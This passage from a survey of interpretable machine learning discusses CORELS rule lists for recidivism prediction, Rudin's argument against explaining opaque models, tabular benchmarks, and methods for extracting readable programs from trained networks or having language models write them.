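where each function depends on one feature, or sometimes two. A reader can look at the curve for age, for instance, and see where the predicted risk rises. A widely used version, the explainable boosting machine or EBM, builds its curves from many small decision trees. An additive model with thirty features has at least thirty curves, so people can inspect it piece by piece but can hardly work out a prediction in their heads.

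### How CORELS finds the best list

Finding the best rule list is hard because there are so many possible lists. Angelino and colleagues' recidivism data, described below, yielded about 122 candidate conditions, which can form 1.8 million different lists of three rules and about 5 × 10²⁰ lists of ten. Their program, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), finds the best list without trying them all.

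CORELS builds lists from the top down. Since the first matching rule decides a case, later rules cannot undo a mistake made by an earlier one. Every list that begins with the same opening rules must therefore have an R of at least

share of all cases the opening rules get wrong + λ × number of opening rules

In the same example of 1,000 cases with λ at 0.01, the best list so far might have an R of 0.210. If an opening rule gets 205 cases wrong, any list that starts with it must have an R of at least 0.205 + 0.01 = 0.215, so CORELS can discard all of those lists. With 122 conditions, this comparison eliminates 14,520 three-rule lists and every longer list with the same opening rule.

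The program can also check one step ahead. An opening rule with 192 errors has a minimum of 0.202, which is below 0.210, but adding another rule would raise the minimum to 0.212. CORELS therefore checks the one-rule list and ignores its extensions. It also discards any rule that correctly classifies less than a share λ of the cases, because such a rule cannot reduce the error enough to offset the penalty for adding it. When two openings contain the same conditions in a different order, it keeps only the better one.

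Once CORELS has examined or eliminated every possible opening, the best list it has found is the best possible. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that the search order can change how long this takes but not the optimal score. On records of police stops in New York, with λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in 0.008 seconds on average and needed about 70 seconds to prove that no list was better. With λ at 0.0025, the best lists had six to ten rules, and the whole run took about 27 minutes.

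The proof is useful when a short list performs badly. With an ordinary program, the developer cannot tell whether the program missed a better short list or none exists. But the proof covers only the training data, the chosen λ and the candidate conditions that the developer supplied, and it cannot show that the labels were right.

### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person, and its owner keeps the formula secret. ProPublica, a news organisation, published records of people in Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. Angelino and colleagues used 6,907 of these records to fit rule lists that predict whether a person will be charged with a new crime within two years.

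Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one of the results. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is also one of the developers of CORELS. In slightly different words, the complete model is:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
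3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first line applies to a man of 19 with no prior offences, so the model predicts that he will be arrested. None of the first three lines applies to a man of 40 with three prior offences, so the model predicts that he won't be. Many people would find it odd that the man with a clean record gets the worse prediction. They can see that his age and sex are the only reasons for it, and his lawyer could challenge the prediction without an expert witness.

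Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and tested lists almost identical to this one on each part, after fitting them to the other nine. The lists were right 66.5 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 percent when they counted a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest. That difference is three or four people in a test group of about 690, and results varied more than that between groups. A judge sees a COMPAS score from 1 to 10, so a test at a single cut-off may leave out some of the information in the score.

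Neither result is impressive. Since 46 percent of the people in the data were charged again, a rule that predicted "no arrest" for everyone would be right 54 percent of the time. The secret formula, using 130 facts, and the three rules each improved on that by about 12 percentage points.

Matching COMPAS is weak evidence that readable models can match complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company released it. But Angelino and colleagues also tested large machine-learned models on the same data, including random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

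The short list is also easier to apply correctly. Rudin says that typing errors are common in COMPAS forms. If each fact has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 73 percent of forms with 130 facts will contain at least one error. With three facts, only 3 percent will.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

A model is opaque if people cannot follow it, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Many developers fit a second, simpler model to the opaque model's answers and present it as an explanation. Rudin argues that for serious decisions they should use a readable model from the start.

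She argues that an explanation that always matched the opaque model would make that model unnecessary, and that any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person who receives it cannot know whether their case is one of those.

The second model can also match the first model's predictions for different reasons. Suppose the first model predicts arrest from only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model fitted to those predictions might use race, wrongly suggesting that the first model predicts arrest because a person is Black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

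A judge may also need to combine a score with facts the score leaves out. The seriousness of the current crime is not an input to COMPAS, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The four lines above leave it out too, but anyone who reads them can see that.

The argument about the 10 percent is weaker than it sounds, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the same cases and find where their answers differ. It is harder to detect when the models agree for different reasons, because the answers look the same. Even so, an imperfect explanation can reveal a fault. Rudin's paper describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared in some images and indicated the type of machine. She accepts that an explanation fitted afterwards would have exposed this. Such explanations can help engineers look for faults, but they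 are a poor basis for telling a defendant why he was refused bail.

Her other main claim is that opaque models are often unnecessary. She calls it a myth that more readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables with meaningful columns. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Performance improved more when her team could read the results and correct the errors they noticed in the data.

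Rudin also offers a technical reason. A limited amount of noisy data usually fits many different models about equally well, and these models are together called the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. She presents this as a hypothesis, and any single dataset could be an exception. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to find all the near-best rule lists for a dataset, so developers can see how many there are.

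When Angelino and colleagues removed sex from the Florida data, CORELS found a list of two rules. It predicts arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy is again comparable to that of COMPAS, but it predicts no arrest for the 19-year-old with a clean record, for whom the other list predicts arrest. Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either list, so a person has to choose on other grounds, such as whether a court should count a defendant's sex against him.

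### Images, text and newer models for tables

Rudin limits her strongest claim to data with meaningful features. In a camera image, the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether there is a stop sign ahead, so a short rule about three pixels would be easy to read but useless. Single words carry more meaning than pixels, but "guilty" means something different after "not", and a rule that covered every such combination would soon become long. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly argues that trees cannot outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features, because each question in a tree concerns a single feature.

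Some image models are partly readable. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were adapted from. A reader can see which parts were compared, but the similarity scores still come from a large learned function.

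Tables are the better test of her claim, and short models now face stronger competition there. TabPFN, presented in *Nature* in 2025, is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. A user supplies a table of labeled past cases along with the new cases, and the network returns predictions without further fitting. *TabPFN* (2025), an introduction to the method for statisticians, quotes the developers' claim that it outperforms all earlier methods "by a wide margin" on tables of up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN has no rule to print out, because each prediction depends on the whole table and all the network's parameters.

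*TabArena* (2025) compares methods on tables and rates them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. A higher score means a method wins more often. The EBM, the readable additive model, scored 1,292. TabPFN's second version scored 1,414, and the best method, a tuned combination of neural networks, scored 1,569. By the usual Elo formula, TabPFN would beat the EBM on about 67 percent of tables, and the best method would on about 83 percent.

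Opaque models have improved since then. In the October 2026 standings reported in *TabAbax* (2026), the TabAbax model came eleventh of 99 methods with 1,676 points, behind several newer models of the same general type as TabPFN. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by that model's developers, gives TabPFN-3.5 a score of 1,866. The benchmark's 51 tables are a broad sample, which its organisers selected from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). These results make it hard to argue that readable models always perform as well as opaque ones.

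But Elo scores are based on wins, so a method can score well by winning often by tiny margins. *TabTune* (2025) reports that TabPFN and similar models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, which are large collections of trees and not readable either. The advantage also depends on the data. In a set of medical comparisons in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than a standard boosted-tree program on four tables and lower on four. It scored 0.842 against 0.828 on a diabetes table, but 0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records.

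These figures do not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a three-line rule. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tables. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at yes-or-no predictions, which include most of the decisions discussed here, and a table's properties did not reliably indicate which method would do best on it. The methods that most strongly favoured short models took considerably longer to train. The paper also cites an earlier comparison, centred on additive models, that found strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and readability.

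Keeping a model short enough to read probably sacrifices the least accuracy when the outcome is hard to predict by any method. In the Florida data, even the large models were wrong about a third of the time, and there was little more for a complex model to capture. *TabAbax* warns that its model may do worse on noisy real data because the developers filtered out artificial tables with weak patterns before training.

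A developer can measure how much accuracy a readable model loses on a particular decision by fitting it and an opaque model to the same table and comparing them on new cases. Rudin herself recommends opaque models for setting such a baseline. There is little reason to give up a readable rule over a gap of half a percentage point. If the gap is four points, the readable rule makes 400 more mistakes in every 10,000 decisions, and those responsible would need a good reason to accept them. The developer can also try to narrow the gap. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses an opaque model to choose which pairs of features an additive model should combine.

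### Policing habits in a readable rule

The Florida list is fully readable, but it was trained on records that police and prosecutors produced. Suppose two 30-year-old men have each committed five offences. Police patrol heavily where the first man lives and recorded four of his offences, but they recorded only two of the second man's. The list's third line predicts arrest for the first man, and its fourth line predicts no arrest for the second.

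The label has the same weakness because it records new charges rather than new crimes. If both men reoffend at the same rate, the one in the heavily patrolled area is more likely to be charged, and the prediction about him will count as correct.

Angelino and colleagues included race among the features in one set of runs, and none of the best lists used it. Yet both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrest much more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Black defendants were younger on average and had an average of 4.4 past crimes on record, compared with 2.6 for White defendants. The threshold in the third line, more than three past crimes, falls between those averages. Angelino and colleagues argue that the gap in errors therefore does not prove that COMPAS is racially biased, provided that age and criminal history are legitimate factors. The records are not enough to decide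 whether they are, because they do not show how much of the difference in recorded crimes comes from offending and how much from policing.

Another of their lists has a similar problem. It predicts whether police in New York will find a weapon on someone they frisk or search. It predicts a weapon if the stop was on transit authority property or the officer's reason was a "suspicious bulge" or "suspicious object". The data cover only people whom officers had already decided to frisk or search, and officers found weapons on about 5 percent of them. Two of the list's three conditions also record an officer's suspicion.

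A reader may miss these problems, but the lines that contain them are visible and can be questioned. A defence lawyer can ask which offences count towards "more than three". The county could drop minor offences whose recording depends heavily on where police patrol, then run CORELS again. It could then see which lines change and how many more predictions are wrong. Those predictions would still be scored against new charges, so the county would also need evidence from outside police records, such as surveys of crimes people have committed or suffered.

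## Extracting a program from a trained network

CORELS fitted the Florida lists directly to the records, but many organisations already have a trained network that works well and want to read it before deciding whether to replace it. Program extraction produces readable code that imitates such a network. Developers can run the network in many situations and fit a short program to its outputs, or examine its parameters and work out what procedure they carry out.

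The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the program gives the same answer as the network. A program that agrees with the network in 970 of 1,000 cases has a fidelity of 97 percent, whether or not those answers are right.

### How VIPER copies a network's behaviour

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) present a method called VIPER. It copies networks trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a numerical reward. One of their networks plays the Atari game Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. A player gains a point for winning a round and loses one for losing it. The network chooses between up, down and stay, and VIPER turns it into a decision tree as follows:

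1. Let the network play ten games, and record each situation together with the move the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, favouring situations in which a wrong move is expensive.
3. Fit a decision tree to that set.
4. Let the tree play ten games, and record the move the network would have made in each situation the tree reached.
5. Add these records to the earlier ones and return to step 2.

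After 80 rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

Step 4 is needed because the network plays too well for its own games to include many recoveries. It rarely lets the ball get far from the paddle. A tree trained only on those games might make one slightly wrong move, land in a situation it has no example of, and drift further off course. When the tree plays, it produces these situations, and the network supplies the right move for each.

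This loop comes from an older method called DAgger. VIPER's addition is the weighting in step 2. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the network expects if it makes move a in situation s and then plays on as usual, and let V(s) be the value of the move it would choose itself. The weight of a situation is

V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any move

In an invented example, when the ball is flying away from the paddle, the three moves are worth 5.00, 5.00 and 4.98, so the weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to arrive, they are worth 5.0, 4.5 and 4.0, so the weight is 1. VIPER is therefore 50 times as likely to draw the second situation, which concentrates the tree's limited number of questions on situations where the choice of move affects the score.

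Bastani and colleagues also prove that choosing the program that agrees most often with the network can select the wrong one. They imagine a corridor with a prize at the right-hand end and a slightly larger one through an exit just before the left-hand end. The network walks left and takes the exit. A program that always goes left agrees with the network at every step except the exit, so it wins nothing, even though its agreement approaches 100% as the corridor gets longer. One that always goes right disagrees with the network at almost every step but wins a prize nearly as large.

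For Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won all 21 rounds, as the network did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play equally well. VIPER's smaller tree still has 384 questions and 385 possible endings. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on more readable trees, argues that anyone can trace how a VIPER tree reached one decision, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check, a less demanding aim. Trees remain the most common choice for this kind of copying. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 34 works that imitate an opaque network with something more readable, 17 of which use decision trees.

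### ORCAID's shorter rules

A Pong player chooses among three moves, but controlling many machines means setting a quantity, such as how hard to accelerate. An ordinary decision tree gives one fixed number at the end of each branch, so it needs many branches to approximate a smooth change. VIPER's tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, against the network's 4,189.

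*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) lets each question combine several features, such as "is twice the position plus the speed below 1?", and puts a short formula at the end of each branch. It then merges neighbouring regions where a single formula fits well enough and drops features that make little difference. Like VIPER, it runs its own rules and queries the network for the action it would have taken.

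In one test, a car at the bottom of a valley has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed to climb out. ORCAID reduced the network to two rules. If x is the car's position and v its velocity, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rules are:

- if any of three conditions on position and velocity holds, push with force 0.8x + 0.4;
- otherwise, push with force 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9.

The first formula is always positive and the second always negative, so a reader can see that the conditions determine which way to push. These two rules performed as well as the network.

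Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with three other methods on nine control tasks. ORCAID earned at least as much reward as the others on every task except half-cheetah, where Cubist had a statistically insignificant lead. ORCAID's rules were smaller than Cubist's on every task. Ordinary trees and the third method sometimes earned less than 75 percent of the network's reward. Programs that matched the network's actions more closely on average did not always earn more reward, because small deviations can build up over a run.

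The rules also helped find weaknesses in the networks. If a network balances a pole well when the pole leans left but less well when it leans right, developers can mirror the rule for left leans and let it override the network for right leans. Such changes increased the reward on several tasks.

The evidence that people can read the rules is weaker because no people took part. Six language models graded the rules from 1 to 5. In the valley task they gave ORCAID 4.3 and an ordinary tree 2.1, but the ordinary tree scored slightly higher on two of the nine tasks.

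### Olah's picture and MIPS

Chris Olah, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a network's parameters produce its behaviour), has a more ambitious goal. A compiler turns code that people write into machine instructions. Olah imagines the reverse, a process that turns a network into code people can understand. He accepts that this code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. On one working definition, faithful means that the code could replace the network with no loss of accuracy.

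A decision rule with that much code would be hard to review. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and one person reading 1,000 lines a day would need about 27 years to read ten million of them. Large teams maintain such code by dividing it into named parts that each do a definite job. Extracted code would need a similar structure before anyone could review it in the time available.

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process for very small networks. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. In one network that adds two binary numbers, the 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits, one for the digit to write down and one for the carry.

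MIPS then made a table showing which cluster followed each combination of cluster and input digits. With four clusters and four possible pairs of digits, the table has 16 rows. MIPS looked for the shortest formulas that reproduced it and put them into a Python program. In words, they are:

- the new digit is 1 if an odd number of the old carry and the two input digits are 1;
- the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three are 1.

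This is the addition children learn at school, in base two. To add 3 and 1, or 011 and 001, the program starts at the right, writes 0 and carries 1, writes 0 and carries 1 again, then writes 1. The result is 100, or 4.

Python code can still be hard to read. MIPS at first produced lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190" from a network trained to add the last five numbers in a list. After simplifying the network's parameters, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

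MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, to write code for the tasks from examples. It solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. Reading a network can therefore recover procedures that a language model of the time could not infer from examples.

The tasks favoured MIPS, because Michaud and colleagues kept only those that a network had learned with 100 percent accuracy. MIPS still failed when the hidden states were too noisy to sort into clean values, or when the network used continuous quantities, as it did to find the most common number in a list. A network trained on an admissions panel's decisions would be even harder to convert into a program, because the panel probably followed no exact procedure that MIPS could recover.

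### Circuits in language models

In an ordinary language model, nearly every neuron connects to many others, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this during training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. They forced most of the weights, which set the strength of the network's connections, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

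For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance, holding each removed part at its average value. They call what remains a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit handles quotation marks. In Python, a quoted piece of text has to close with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

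Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted this mistake from the mechanism, without first seeing a wrong answer. When they tested it, the full model made the mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

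Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team has not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. Someone would still have to turn each circuit diagram into code.

Training a sparse model also does not explain a network that a company already uses. In a preliminary experiment, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and passed the change through a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark.

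*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the existing model instead. It approximates a large matrix of weights as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros. The paper does this for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with about 27 billion parameters, and for all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the much smaller GPT-2 Small. After some further training, the converted GPT-2 had a prediction error of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and needed less than 1 percent as much training text.

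The result is again a set of circuits whose parts are only partly readable. Yan and colleagues examined six prominent units in a circuit for comparing numbers. In other text, four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements, and two to grammar or names. Converting one matrix in a large model also falls far short of reading the whole model, which is what Olah imagines.

### What a fidelity score can hide

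Suppose a network screens 10,000 job applications and rejects 50 good candidates because their CVs show a long career break. An extracted program leaves out the rule about career breaks but otherwise matches the network. It agrees with the network on 9,950 applications, so its fidelity is 99.5 percent. A reviewer reads the program, finds no objectionable line and approves it. If the company keeps using the network, the network will still reject 1 applicant in 200 for a reason the reviewer never saw.

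Methods that keep programs short are likely to drop this kind of line. For instance, CORELS with λ set at 0.01 would not add a rule for a habit that affects only 0.5 percent of cases. VIPER's weighting would help only if the reward included the harm to those 50 people, and a reward for matching past decisions would not include it.

The company could have someone read the cases in which the program and the network disagree. In this example all 50 would involve career breaks, and the pattern would be obvious. In practice there would be other disagreements. If the program also differed from the network on 300 unrelated applications, only one disagreement in seven would come from the habit. The test also has to include affected applicants, and a random sample of 100 applications has a 61 percent chance of containing none. Measuring fidelity separately for applicants with career breaks would expose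 the problem, but someone would first have to think of checking that group.

A reviewer who treats an extracted program as a description of the network can also make the opposite error, blaming the network for a fault that extraction introduced. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. An automated check then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, though Bastani and colleagues could not say whether it failed in others.

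A circuit can also be an incomplete account of what its components do. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine. The explanation does not cover what the other 32 do on different text.

### Running the program in the network's place

The company can avoid the problem with the 50 candidates by using the extracted program to make the decisions instead of the network. The reviewer has then read the rule that is in use, and it contains nothing about career breaks. If the program had copied the habit, the reviewer could have found the line and deleted it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest using ORCAID's rules in this way.

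Fidelity then matters much less than how well the program does the job, which developers have to test separately. They can also fix the faults they find. Bastani and colleagues fixed the simplified Pong tree by adding one question at the top that selected a safer move in the situations where the tree had failed. When they ran the check again, it proved that the tree would never lose.

The loss in performance varies. VIPER's Pong tree performed as well as the network, while its half-cheetah tree scored 4.2 percent lower. For hiring, the choice of measure matters. If a company scored the program against past decisions that contained the same habit, removing the habit would appear as a loss of half a percentage point.

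If a short program is going to make the decisions, the company may not need a network. It can often fit a readable model directly to a table of past cases. In control tasks, though, a network can help train the program. On a standard test of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a method that trained a decision tree without a network scored about 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER, which used a network to train its tree, scored the full 200 with a tree that had a single branching point.

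Replacing a network with a program is harder when the input is an image. The Pong network played from the screen, but the tree received positions and speeds that other software had extracted. A car could similarly use a network to detect stop signs and a readable program to make the car stop at them. This would remove a learned rolling stop from the driving decision, but the car would still drive past any sign the network missed.

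## Having language models write the rule as code

Extraction starts from a trained network. A company could instead ask a language model to write the decision program directly, then ask for corrections until the program worked. *Constructability* (Segerie and Gédéon, 2024) proposes building entire AI systems this way. They developed the idea at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, and describe it as still speculative.

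The language model would write the code but would not be part of the finished product. A bank, for instance, could have a model write the code for its loan decisions and then run only that code, so the bank would be using a written rule even though a neural network wrote it.

### One reviewed change at a time

Software teams usually change shared code through pull requests. A pull request is a proposed edit that other people can read and test before anyone adds it to the program. Constructability builds an AI system out of such edits:

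1. Start with a simple program, which a language model may have written.
2. Run it and find something it does badly or cannot do.
3. Have a language model write a change that fixes this.
4. Test the change, and have people and other language models review it.
5. Add the change if it passes, then return to step 2.

For a program that plays Go, Segerie and Gédéon suggest using KataGo, a strong neural Go program, to find the move that lost a game. One language model would explain the correct move, and another would turn the explanation into code. A dishwashing robot would go through the same process in simulation before handling real dishes. Developers would check all the code before release, and the system would not keep learning afterward.

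Segerie and Gédéon claim four benefits. The system would be transparent, because reviewers could find the part that sets its aims. If a program meant to catch cobras started to farm them, reviewers could see that in the code. The system would be editable, because developers could remove an unwanted rule directly. It would be overseeable, because they could test each part separately and have language models review the code. It would also be version-controlled, so anyone could look up which change introduced a line, and why.

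Their example of an edit is a résumé scorer that has learned to penalise signs that an applicant is a woman. In plain code, they argue, a developer could see the penalty and delete it without retraining the system. Avoiding retraining is an advantage because retraining can move the penalty to another variable. In the admissions example, the group column's effect shifted onto club membership when the model was fitted without that column. Deleting one line from a finished program leaves the other lines unchanged, so they can't pick up the deleted line's effect in the same way.

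The deletion may not last, though. If the company tests its scorer against past hiring decisions, step 2 of the loop will flag the missing penalty as a fault, and a language model may restore it by adding a line about career breaks. To prevent this, the company would have to change the test as well as the code.

### The flower prototype

Segerie and Gédéon accept that some tasks may need neural networks at first. For these, they would use small, specialised networks that people can understand. They tried this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by recognising one class of flower, mostly daisies.

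They described the flower as a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and the flower head as petals and a disk. Segment Anything, an image-processing model, cut the photographs into pieces. Four networks, each with 960 parameters, learned to recognise petals, disks, leaves and stems. A network with 25 parameters combined the petal and disk signals to find flower heads, and another of the same size made the final decision.

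The four part-recognisers were each right about 90 percent of the time, and the flower-head network was right 85 percent of the time. The full prototype scored 76 percent on a test where half the pictures showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. An ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters scored 92 percent. The prototype made three times as many mistakes, even though its six networks had 3,890 parameters in total.

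In the most encouraging result, Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal network with another that they had trained separately on slightly different data, and saw no noticeable drop in accuracy. If this holds for larger systems, developers could review and replace one part without retraining the others.

The prototype did not test the whole loop. Segerie and Gédéon wanted a language model to sort the image segments into petals, leaves and so on, but the two they considered, LLaVA and Claude, were too unreliable, so they sorted the segments by hand. A newer model might manage the sorting, which would save labour but probably not close the accuracy gap, since the prototype already used human sorting. The prototype also still used a neural network for recognition, with no plain code for what a petal looks like.

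In a related trial, Claude wrote descriptions of how an object's features fit together. For example, it worked out that safety warnings and a construction company's details indicate a posted sign, which indicates a temporary fence. But its description kept getting longer as it saw more images.

### Stockfish and its deleted evaluation

Segerie and Gédéon's main evidence that plain code can be highly capable is Stockfish, a chess program that plays better than any human. By their count, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 Elo points between versions 1.0 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that rating gap, the later version would be expected to score about 99 percent of the points in a match against the earlier one. Contributors improved the program through pull requests, which an automatic system tested.

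Stockfish chooses a move by searching through possible moves and replies and scoring the positions it reaches. Until 2020 it scored them with a formula that experts had built from chess concepts and tuned through automatic testing. In August of that year the developers added a neural network that could do the same job, after training it on the scores of millions of positions. According to Stockfish's announcement, the version with the network won 24,193 games in a test of 60,000, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, an advantage of about 93 Elo points.

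The developers kept the old formula for five more releases, in case the network or the search could use it, then deleted it in July 2023. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* calls the formula "probably the best of its class" but "unimportant for the engine's strength". It took up about a quarter of the code, and the program used it only in positions that one side had nearly won, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Removing it weakened the program by roughly 2 Elo points.

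Segerie and Gédéon published their argument the following year, but used evidence only from the period before the network. That evidence shows that short, readable code can beat every human at a hard task. The later history shows that a learned evaluation can beat the best readable one, and that developers who want only strength will then stop maintaining the readable version.

The search is still written as code, and the developers refined it again for Stockfish 18, whose networks they could train on over 100 billion positions. Chess therefore suggests that people can write the procedure for looking ahead while a network learns to judge what it finds. Someone who needed a readable evaluation could still have used the old formula in 2020 and expected to score about 37 percent against the new version. That loss would matter a lot in a chess tournament, but a court or a hospital might accept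 a comparable one.

Chess programs are also unusually easy to test, because everyone agrees what a win is and a computer can play 60,000 games to find out whether a change helps. Developers of a hiring program have no such measure, so they must either compare its choices with past decisions, which include bad habits, or wait years to see how the new employees perform.

### Rules for picking start-up founders

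Researchers have since had language models write rules for several tasks, including steel rolling, which the next section covers. The task closest to hiring is choosing which start-up founders to invest in. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used 4,500 anonymised profiles listing each founder's education, jobs and earlier companies. Each profile had a label for whether the founder's company had later floated on the stock market, been bought or raised more than $500 million. Nine percent of the founders had succeeded by this definition.

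GPT-5.2 read 120 of the profiles, half of them successful, and wrote 30 rules in Python. One checks whether the founder attended a top-50 university and has already sold a company or taken one public. Ordinary software then ran every rule on all 4,500 founders. It was set to keep rules that matched between 1 and 50 percent of founders and whose matches had a success rate significantly above average. A simple statistical model gave each remaining rule a weight. In a second round, GPT-5.2 was given the successful founders the rules had missed and wrote 30 more rules.

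Asking a language model to apply 30 rules to every founder would take 135,000 separate answers, and those answers might change from one run to the next. Code returns the same answer every time and takes almost no compute.

In the table, precision is the share of chosen founders who succeeded, and recall is the share of successful founders that the method chose. F0.5 combines the two and gives more weight to precision.

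| Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules, first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Written rules, second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, judging founders directly | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| o3, judging founders directly | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Mahesh and colleagues say that their method outperforms GPT-4o. After the second round, it does so on precision but not on F0.5. GPT-5 had the highest precision, at 59 percent, but its F0.5 was only about 16 percent because it chose very few founders.

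The results are best treated as rough. By the standard formula, a precision of 37.5 percent and a recall of 16.3 percent give an F0.5 of 29.8 percent, not the reported 25.0. Mahesh and colleagues selected the rules by their success among all 4,500 founders and then tested the model on parts of the same group, which tends to make the rules look better than they are. The second-round rule with the highest success rate, about experience in computer security, covers only about 17 founders, although the study's own filter should have rejected any rule that covered fewer than 45.

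The final decision uses no neural network, and people can read each rule and its weight. One of the strongest rules in the first round favours founders who attended a top-10 university, whose success rate was 2.18 times the average. An investor who considers this unfair can delete that rule. A problem with the label is harder to notice. Raising $500 million depends partly on what other investors like, so a rule that predicts it may repeat their preferences, much as predictions of healthcare cost repeated unequal access to care.

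The approach also needs structured data. Its rules can check a job title or a company's size, but Mahesh and colleagues say that handling patterns in written job descriptions may require a hybrid system.

### Programs for factories and simulated vehicles

Short programs can also replace networks in planning and control, and a language model does not always have to write them. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) studies factories where each job has to pass through several machines in a set order, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use rules of thumb, such as doing the shortest operation first.

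ProRL, a method by Hu, Zhang and Baier, produces a program that switches between five job-scheduling rules as conditions change. One such program computes a weighted sum of five measures, including the share of machines that are free. If the sum is positive, the program favours the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise it computes a second sum to choose between the job with the fewest operations left and the one with the shortest operation. A search procedure finds the program's structure, and a statistical method tunes the weights. The researchers used a language model only to explain a finished program in words.

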